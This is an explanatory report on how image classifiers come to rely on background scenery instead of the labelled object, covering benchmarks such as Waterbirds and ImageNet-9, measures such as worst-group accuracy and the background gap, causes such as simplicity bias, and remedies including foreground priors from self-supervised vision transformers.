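# Background shortcuts in image classifiers and saliency maps as foreground priors

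## Foregrounds, backgrounds and how reliance on them is measured

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the labels on many example photographs. Most photographs of cows also contain grass, so a network that answers "cow" whenever there is grass will be right most of the time. This kind of rule is called a background shortcut because it predicts the label from the scene behind the object. It fails when the object and scene don't appear together as usual.

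One family of remedies gives the classifier a rough estimate of which part of the image is the object, called a foreground prior, and then hides, replaces or down-weights the rest. People can draw this estimate by hand, but since 2021 researchers have been able to get it with less work from certain networks that are trained without labels and roughly mark the main object. Whether the remedy makes classifiers more reliable depends a good deal on how researchers define background and score the results.

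### Average error and unfamiliar scenes

Standard training minimises an average. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Given n training pairs, the procedure searches for

θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a classifier to minimise its average error over the n training images. Each image has the same weight, 1/n, so a rare kind of image has little effect on the average. If cows on sand make up one percent of the data and the classifier gets all of them wrong, its error rate rises by one percentage point.

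The usual test does not detect a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Researchers split their images at random into a training set and a test set, so both come from the same distribution, and grass appears with cows as often in one as in the other. The errors appear under distribution shift, when the classifier is used on images from a different distribution. Such images are called out-of-distribution (OOD), which here mostly means that they show familiar objects on unusual backgrounds.

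Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned these positions. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere. A rule based on shape would have passed both tests, but many unintended rules would also have passed the first, such as counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on data from the training distribution cannot separate these rules, so a test has to break the correlation on purpose.

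The field's standard example, a cow on a beach, comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). They ran three photographs through a commercial recognition service, which labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also at the water's edge, the most specific animal label was "mammal". Three photographs can only illustrate the problem, so Beery and colleagues measured it using camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on ten locations had an error rate of 19.06% on other images from those locations and 41.04% on images from nine new ones, with the same species in the same region. Lighting also differs between sites, so the background may not be the only cause of the increase. Isolating its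 effect requires keeping the animal fixed and changing only what is behind it, which in turn requires a record of which pixels belong to the animal and which to the background.

### Masks and groups

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give a convenient notation. An image x is a grid of H × W pixels, each with a few colour values. A mask m is a grid of the same height and width that holds 1 where the pixel belongs to the object and 0 elsewhere. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

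foreground = x ⊙ m,  background = x ⊙ (1 − m),

and the two add up to x. The foreground consists of the pixels of the object that the label names, and the background is everything else. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the bicycle is background if the label is "dog" and foreground if the label is "bicycle". A mask made without knowledge of the label can therefore be a perfect outline of the wrong thing.

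Multiplying an object's pixels by zero turns them black but doesn't erase the object's outline. The background x ⊙ (1 − m) of a cow picture has a black, cow-shaped hole, and a classifier can use that silhouette. Experiments meant to test the background alone have to fill the hole or otherwise hide its shape.

Each background has a type a, such as grass or sand. A group is a pair g = (y, a) of class and background type, so two animals and two backgrounds give four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Roder and Schweighofer assume that the foreground determines y and the background determines a. A shortcut becomes possible when y and a are correlated in the training data.

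A ground-truth mask is either drawn by people or derived from how the image was composed. Ordinary photographs come without masks, so an estimated mask has to be used instead.

### Vision transformers

Many of the estimates come from a vision transformer, a type of network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, which brings the total in this example to 197 tokens. The class token corresponds to no patch and serves to summarise the whole image. A small classification layer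 takes only this token's final vector as input.

Between input and output the tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each of them self-attention mixes the tokens. Every token i produces a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and token i takes in the sum of all the values vⱼ weighted by aᵢⱼ. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units that the field calls heads. If i is the class token, its weights on the 196 patches form a 14 × 14 picture, an attention map. The mixing has a less convenient side. Since any patch can draw on any other from the first layer onwards, the final token at the position of the cow's flank may carry a good deal of information about the grass.

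Such a network can also be trained without labels, through self-supervised pretraining, which uses a training task built from the images themselves. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presented one such method, DINO, which uses a student network and a teacher network of the same design. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives those and several small crops. Training adjusts the student so that its output on one crop matches the teacher's output on another. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. After this training, the class token's attention in the last layer followed object boundaries more clearly than in vision transformers trained on labels. *Teaching Matters* (2022), which compares differently trained vision transformers, also describes DINO's last-layer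 attention as tending to line up with the salient foreground object.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second, patch-level task in which the student has to match the teacher's tokens for patches hidden only from the student. The training set was 142 million images that an automatic pipeline selected for their similarity to curated collections. The resulting features work well frozen, that is, without further training of the network. Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), has 7 billion weights and cleaner patch features. A network of this family can supply the foreground map, serve as the classifier's backbone (the part that turns an image into features), or do both. When it does both, a gain in robustness may come mainly from the better features rather than the map.

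### Two things called saliency

The literature uses "saliency map" in two senses. In the older sense, saliency is a property of the picture, independent of any classifier. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021) describes saliency models as predictors of which areas of an image attract human attention and eye fixation. Similarly, in this report a saliency map scores each region by how likely it is to belong to the main object, without reference to any classifier's decision. DINO's attention map can serve as one because the network has never had a list of classes to choose between.

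*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the term "saliency map" in a different sense. It takes a trained classifier's score S_c(x) for a class c and computes the derivative of that score with respect to each colour channel of each pixel. A pixel's value in the resulting "class saliency map" is the largest absolute derivative over its channels. A high value means that a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. This report uses "attribution map" for any map that scores regions by their contribution to a particular classifier's decision.

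An attribution map matches the foreground only if the classifier bases its decision on the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and they turned their maps into object outlines for a localisation contest with some success. But if a classifier labels an image "cow" because of the grass, a faithful attribution map will highlight the grass, which makes it useless as a foreground prior. A saliency map that outlines the cow perfectly is also no evidence that the classifier uses the cow. A more direct test is to change the background and count the classifier's errors.

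### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the most widely used test of this kind, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took a collection of bird photographs with a pixel-level mask for every bird and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a separate collection, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class were placed on the matching type of scene and 5% on the other.

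| Bird | Background | Training images | Rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | all correct |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | all wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | all wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | all correct |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird" gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It scores 0% on both waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water.

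Worst-group accuracy can reveal a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. It is the lowest accuracy in any group, WGA = min_g Acc_g, where each group here is a combination of animal and background. Suppose a classifier labels 200 test photographs and gets 88 of 90 cows on grass right, 4 of 10 cows on sand, 87 of 90 camels on sand and 7 of 10 camels on grass. Its average accuracy is 186/200, or 93%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Because the worst group has only 10 photographs, one more correct answer there would raise its accuracy to 50%. A low worst-group accuracy also doesn't identify the cause by itself, since some classes are harder than others. Comparing the same class on different backgrounds is more informative, and here the accuracy for cows is 98% on grass and 40% on sand.

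Sagawa and colleagues divided each class in the Waterbirds test set evenly between land and water backgrounds to get enough images in the rare groups. On this test set, the background-only rule would have a plain average accuracy of 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which raises the rule's average to 95.0%. Roder and Schweighofer report the plain average. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are therefore not always comparable between papers, but worst-group accuracy is the same under either convention.

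The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, is balanced in the same way. Sagawa and colleagues point out that in real applications, validation data would typically be as skewed as the training data. The balanced set makes the benchmark somewhat easier than real applications, because a classifier that relies on the background scores lower even on plain validation accuracy.

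### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Waterbirds has two classes and a correlation between bird and background that its makers added deliberately. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied how much classifiers depend on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs. They took images from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, and merged its fine-grained categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class. It comes in several versions that differ only in how the foreground and background are treated, and four of these matter most here.

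| Version | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random image of a random class |

For the last three, Xiao and colleagues outlined the object with GrabCut, an older segmentation algorithm that needs no neural network, then checked the test images by hand and discarded those with bad outlines. To make the replacement backgrounds, they removed the original object along with its whole bounding box, the rectangle around it, and filled the gap by tiling a strip of the surrounding scene. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions because such a network might have learned to repair a damaged flower by adding an insect.

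The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Images in both sets are made by cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background around the object. The subtraction largely cancels the effect of these flaws, whereas comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would include it. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its background gap is 6.0 percentage points, while the difference between Original and Mixed-Rand is 19.9.

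For example, if classifier A scores 90% on Mixed-Same and 75% on Mixed-Rand, its gap is 15 points. If classifier B scores 60% and 58%, its gap is 2 points. B depends less on the background but is less accurate on both sets, so the gap is hard to interpret without the two accuracies. A classifier that used only the foreground would have a gap of zero. One that recognised every background perfectly and ignored the object would score 100% on Mixed-Same and about 11% on Mixed-Rand, where one background in nine matches the object's class by chance, so its gap would be about 89 points.

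The background gap averages over all pairings of object and scene, so it can be small even when a classifier fails on a few of them. Worst-group accuracy reveals such failures, but only for background types that have been labeled. Researchers usually train on Waterbirds itself to test whether a method resists a correlation of known strength, whereas ImageNet-9 can test an already trained classifier for background reliance it learned from other data.

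## Why training makes a classifier rely on the background

A classifier can come to rely on the background for three reasons. In the training images, the background may predict the label better than any object features the network can detect. The background may also be easier to learn than the object, and networks then often use it even when the object predicts the label perfectly. And if the object and background always occur together in training, as when grass appears in every cow image and in no others, a rule that detects grass fits the data as well as one that detects cows. These causes often occur together, but some experiments vary one while holding another fixed.

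### The background as the better cue

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that the background matches the animal in 95% of the training images. The network also forms a guess about the animal from the foreground, which is right 90% of the time because some animals are small, blurred or half hidden. Suppose too that, given the label, the two cues err independently. The rule with the fewest errors then weights each cue by its log-odds,

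w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the cue is right. The rule adds the weight if the cue points to "cow", subtracts it if the cue points to "camel", and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

| Cue | Probability of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 2.94 |
| Foreground, weaker features | 90% | 2.20 |
| Foreground, better features | 97% | 3.48 |

With the weaker features, a classifier using only these two cues makes the fewest errors by following the background whenever they disagree. They disagree on 14% of the images, and there the background is right about twice as often as the foreground (9.5% of all images against 4.5%). This rule scores 95% on average but 0% on cows on sand and camels on grass, even though nothing has gone wrong in training. With the better features, the best rule follows the foreground whenever the cues disagree, and accuracy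 is 97% in all four groups.

The strength of foreground evidence varies between images. A close-up of a cow may be enough to identify it against any background, while a distant silhouette may contribute log-odds of only 1, which an opposing background contributing 2.94 outweighs. Better features therefore reduce the number of images in which the background determines the prediction, but some will usually remain.

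Several background cues can also add up. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a street or country scene. The scene and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both count as background here, because the label names only the car. When the two cues agree, their weights sum to 5.89, so the foreground cue would have to be right 99.7% of the time to outweigh them.

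Some measurements suggest that the bird and the background are about equally reliable cues in Waterbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained and tested an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds birds against plain grey. It classified 95.5% of the birds correctly in the class where it did worse. In the original dataset, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A network with weaker features would have a statistical reason to follow the background.

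*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) shows theoretically that if the shortcut has a lower noise-to-signal ratio than the intended feature, then early in training the shortcut almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples of the class.

### The background as the easier cue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network may not switch to the object even when the object becomes a more reliable cue than the background, because of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A linear feature, with one class below zero and the other above it, needs one piece, while a feature whose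 classes alternate in five bands along a line needs four.

Shah and colleagues first used datasets that described each example by 50 numbers, one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training networks on these datasets, they replaced a feature's values with random draws to break its link to the label. Randomizing the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the other features at once had no effect on the predictions. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

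In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other, with zeros always next to cars and ones next to trucks. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had to classify the photographs alone, so it could have learned to use the photographs too.

The clearest evidence against a purely statistical explanation comes from a dataset in which the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, always did. Small fully connected networks still used the simple feature and scored 94 to 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks reached 100%, so they could learn the better cue. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that photographic backgrounds are simple in this sense,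 but they did not test this with these datasets.

Classifiers rely on the background partly because of the usual loss, cross-entropy. This loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and an image's influence on the next weight update is proportional to 1 − q. With two classes, q starts near 0.5. Once the network has learned to associate grass with cows, it may give a cow on grass q = 0.95, and that image's influence falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Most cow images show grass, so the network already classifies them correctly, and they now have little influence on whether it learns what a cow looks like.

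*Complexity Matters* (2024) analyzes training over time and finds this slowdown. A simpler shortcut shrinks the learning signal for the intended feature earlier, and the network keeps using the shortcut even after it has learned the intended feature.

Longer training does not necessarily stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, according to *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). In its experiments, one feature predicts the label perfectly, while another, the shortcut, has larger numerical values but is only correlated with the label. The training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation was not stuck, yet the classifier used the shortcut wherever it worked and memorised the remaining examples. The paper attributes this to a known bias of standard training towards the largest margin, meaning the widest separation between classes for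 a given size of weights. A feature with large values gives a wide margin with small weights.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of these cues gave the label. Test images then combined, for example, the colour of one class with the shape of another, so the network's answer showed which cue it had learned. Close to 100% of the answers from a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a small vision transformer matched the colour. When colour was not among the cues, the networks relied on size instead.

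Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest network that could fit labels based on that cue. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation needed more than 273,000. They argue that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. To support this, they started training from slightly altered copies of a network that used shape. The larger the alterations, the more often training ended in a network that used colour. The drawings had plain black backgrounds, so the link to scenery is indirect, but green grass and blue water are largely colour cues.

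Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, put reliability and ease into one framework. A cue's predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from a shortcut value z_s and an intended value z_c, each placed along its own random direction, v_s or v_c, in a 100-dimensional input:

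x = α_s v_s z_s + α_c v_c z_c.

Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. Even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues subtracted that classifier's reliance on it from the trained network's and called the difference the shortcut bias. An eight-layer network had a clear bias towards the more available cue when both cues were right 90% of the time. When α_s was high enough, the network also relied more on the shortcut when the shortcut was the less predictive cue. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

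Their theory gives an idea of the exchange rate. It covers very wide two-layer networks and makes several approximations. In a linear network, availability makes no difference. In a network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, the cue with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is its availability and μ is related to its predictivity ρ by

ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2)).

An object cue that is right 99% of the time has μ = 2.33, and a background cue that is right 95% of the time has μ = 1.64. By this formula, the background has more influence when it is more than 1.41 times as available as the object. This number is only illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the availability, a, of a real meadow.

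How available a cue is depends partly on its area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used the colour of each as a cue. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds often fill more of a photograph than the object does.

They then trained the same type of network from scratch on Waterbirds images, fixing the agreement between bird and label at 99% and varying the agreement between background and label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. This is weaker evidence than the results on synthetic data, because a network trained from scratch on 1,200 images probably can't recognise the birds with 99% accuracy. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the log-odds effect.

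Another set of experiments, by Hermann and colleagues, avoids much of this difficulty by changing how the background looks without changing how often it matches the label. Accuracy on birds in front of the wrong scene rose when they enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. The same kinds of change affected a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining made the classifier less dependent on the background overall. These results give a direct reason to expect some benefit from foreground maps, because many methods use them to blank out or weaken the background.

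Availability and predictivity are harder to separate in a trained network than in the generating formula. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. It also finds that landbirds far outnumber waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset and that this imbalance acts as another shortcut, so a misclassified waterbird on land isn't necessarily evidence that the classifier relies on the background.

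### When no training image separates the two rules

Suppose now that every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Let f be a rule that looks only at the animal and h a rule that looks only at the ground. They give the same answer on every training image. If they are also equally confident, then for any weights cᵢ that a training method might put on the images,

Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(f; xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(h; xᵢ, yᵢ).

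No choice of weights makes h look worse than f. Neither more images of the same kind nor a validation set with the same pairing helps. The rule the network learns then depends on which is easier to learn, and that is often the one about the background. Li and colleagues point out that removing shortcuts is theoretically impossible without an inductive bias, an assumption that does not come from the training data.

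This limits a large family of remedies that work by giving some images or groups more weight. One of them is Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss by the loss of the worst group:

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. The method needs a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation, that is, some restraint that stops the network from memorising the training set. Without it, ResNet-50 classified every Waterbirds training image correctly under both methods, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy on test images was 60.0% with ERM and 76.9% with Group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised Group DRO to 84.6% but lowered ERM to 21.3%. So a few exceptions in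 the training set are no guarantee that the network will learn the intended rule from them.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not need group labels for the training images. It first trains an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps and collects the training images that it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on a set in which each of those images appears several times. A classifier that relies on the background should get cows on sand wrong, so the errors should point to the rare groups. If the first classifier trains for too long, it may memorise all the training images and leave no errors to collect. Liu and colleagues choose the number of steps, and how often to repeat the misclassified images, using a smaller validation set that does have group labels.

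Last-layer retraining changes even less. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze all of it except the final classification layer, which they replace with a new one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

Each of these methods needs some images that break the pairing. Without them, Group DRO takes its maximum only over cows on grass and camels on sand, and the background rule classifies both perfectly. Any errors in Just Train Twice are difficult pictures of the usual kind, and last-layer retraining has no balanced set to use. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the two rare groups from the Waterbirds training data, worst-group accuracy dropped to 27.6% with Group DRO and 15.1% with last-layer retraining.

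A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird, then tested it on birds against plain grey. It got 94% right in its worse class, compared with 38.4% in the worst group on ordinary test images. The network had learned the features for recognising birds, but on ordinary images its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

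The networks could have learned much of this from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, which pair an easy digit with a harder picture. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A new final layer fitted on balanced images still recovered the harder cue well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck, where the difference in difficulty was greatest. A network's answers can therefore be completely independent of a complex cue, as Shah and colleagues reported, but the network often still represents that cue internally.

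In such cases, the classifier lacks information about which features to use. A few images that break the pairing of object and background can supply it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest saliency maps and segmentation masks as alternative sources. These would have to locate the object without relying on the correlation that caused the problem.

### Architecture and size

Several experiments suggest that larger or deeper networks can be more prone to shortcuts. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses synthetic data in which the shortcut is far less noisy than the intended feature. It finds that very large models improve average error but worsen error in the worst group, and that this harm disappears when the shortcut is removed. Hermann and colleagues found that shortcut bias grew with network depth on the same dataset.

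The evidence on types of network is less consistent. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to every training image, at a position that depended on the class. On test images without the square, accuracy fell most for vision transformers and least for convolutional networks. Higher learning rates made the drop larger for all three.

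Scimeca and colleagues saw a similar difference. Their vision transformer used only colour, while their ResNet-20 also used size and shape to some extent.

A white square is a poor substitute for a meadow, however. Its position alone marks the class, which may suit vision transformers because they attach a position to every patch. The square also matched the class in every training image, so Suhail and Sethi tested only the case in which a rule based on the square and a rule based on the object fit the training data equally well. Their measure would also be large for an architecture that learns real objects poorly from small datasets, regardless of how much it tends to rely on shortcuts.

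On full-size photographs, the order can reverse. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and they added a similar watermark to all the validation images. Accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and by 8.7 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Both had trained only on ImageNet and had almost the same accuracy on the unmarked images, 76.1% and 75.9%. But a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, lost only 14.8 points. Changing the training alone closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two architectures' losses in accuracy.

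## How strongly trained classifiers depend on backgrounds

Researchers measure how much a classifier depends on the background by changing part of an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Some remove the object, and some replace the background or add noise to it. Others instead collect photographs of animals in unusual places. Results vary so much between these methods that a figure means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

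### Removing the object and swapping the scene

Xiao and colleagues, who built ImageNet-9, also made versions of it without the objects. In one version, tiles of the surrounding background fill the object's whole bounding box, so not even its outline remains. Classifiers trained only on background images of this and similar kinds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, both on other background images and on unaltered photographs, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. Backgrounds therefore carry a good deal of information about the label. But these classifiers had nothing else to learn from, so the result doesn't measure how much of that information a classifier trained on unaltered photographs uses.

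Testing ordinary classifiers on the same images gives a better idea of how strongly they depend on backgrounds. The table compares two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the ImageNet photographs in the nine broad classes.

| Training data | Background only | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
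| ImageNet, nine broad classes | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The architecture is the same, but the background gap is more than twice as large with nine classes. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the finer classes or the larger number of images explained the difference. Their preliminary experiments supported neither explanation, and they left the question open.

More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were slightly better at classifying backgrounds alone. Of five networks trained on the nine classes, the least accurate scored 41.5% on backgrounds and had a gap of 22.0 points, while the most accurate scored 45.7% and had a gap of 13.0 points. This fits the log-odds account, in which a network can be better at recognizing both objects and backgrounds and still make fewer errors when the two suggest different classes.

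For 87.5% of the foregrounds, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is the most quoted figure from the work, but it is a worst case, and a randomly chosen background usually doesn't fool the classifier. A search over many backgrounds can produce a high figure even if each one rarely works. If every background had an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier, trying 200 of them would succeed on 87% of foregrounds. In practice, a few backgrounds caused many of the errors. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 label 52% of the non-insect foregrounds "insect", and at least one insect background did so for 67%, though most had little effect individually.

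Comparing predictions image by image, Xiao and colleagues also found that classifiers labelled about 35% of the test images correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the same object was on a random background. The researchers describe these images as requiring the background. That is probably too strong, because the new background can mislead the classifier, and cutting and pasting causes some errors by itself. The pasted objects were still recognisable, though. The accuracy of a network trained on Mixed-Rand images varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the right foreground, and was only 15% on backgrounds alone.

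### Adding noise to one region

Swapping a scene takes away helpful evidence and adds misleading evidence at the same time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left the scene in place and made it harder to read. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and paid online workers to outline the objects. For an image x with mask m, they drew random noise n for every pixel and made two altered images,

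x_fg = clip(x + n ⊙ m),  x_bg = clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − m)),

where "clip" keeps the colour values within their permitted range. The first has a noisy object and the second a noisy background. If a_fg and a_bg are a classifier's accuracies on the two kinds of image and ā is their average, its relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A classifier with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under foreground noise has an RFS of 0.33. With 60% and 40%, the difference is again 20 points, but the RFS is only 0.20 because a larger difference is possible at an average accuracy of 50%.

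Moayeri and colleagues froze each pretrained network and trained only a new final layer on the ten classes. All the networks then exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images, so differences in basic ability should matter little. On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but for ships and birds, background noise often did more harm.

The training method made a large difference. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to cause errors, gave ResNets the lowest RFS of any group. This was unexpected because earlier work had linked background reliance to greater vulnerability to such changes. Contrastive training also lowered RFS in both ResNets and vision transformers. One contrastive method, SimCLR, teaches a network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of an image and dissimilar vectors for different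 images. Another, CLIP, introduced by OpenAI in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

Transformers trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy image alterations, had a much lower RFS than those trained on a larger dataset. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the alterations caused the difference, although the training data differed too. The transformers' RFS also rose as the noise increased, while the ResNets' RFS stayed about the same.

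Equal noise per pixel adds more total noise to a large background than to a small foreground, which could bias the comparison. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with equal total noise in each region and got similar results. A low RFS still doesn't prove that a classifier uses the background as evidence for a class, because noise behind a bird could disturb the processing of the whole image. The test also doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a noise-free but unusual scene.

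### Covering the object

A more recent method looks for classes that a network recognises from the surroundings. Many classifiers end by averaging the feature vectors h₁, …, h_N from a grid of N image positions and applying a linear layer with weights Θ and offset b. Because the layer is linear, the class scores z for the image equal the average of the scores at the individual positions:

z = (1/N) Σᵢ (Θᵀhᵢ + b).

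Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, used this identity to compute a predicted class for every grid cell in five ImageNet classifiers. He then covered the object's bounding box and ran the networks again. The table gives the share of images in which at least one background cell predicted the correct class.

| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
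| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

The middle column is a poor measure of background dependence. Swin and MaxViT use self-attention, which can carry information about the object into background positions, and their figures fall by more than 50 points once the object is covered. The last column is a closer measure of the evidence in the scene itself.

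For a few classes, covering the object changed almost nothing. "Basketball" and "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, each still appeared in a background cell in 98% of their images with MaxViT and 96% with Swin. Karjauv connects basketball with players and courts, and bearskin with military uniforms. "Web site" stayed at 100% in all five networks. An average over all classes hides these cases, where a foreground map would change the available evidence most.

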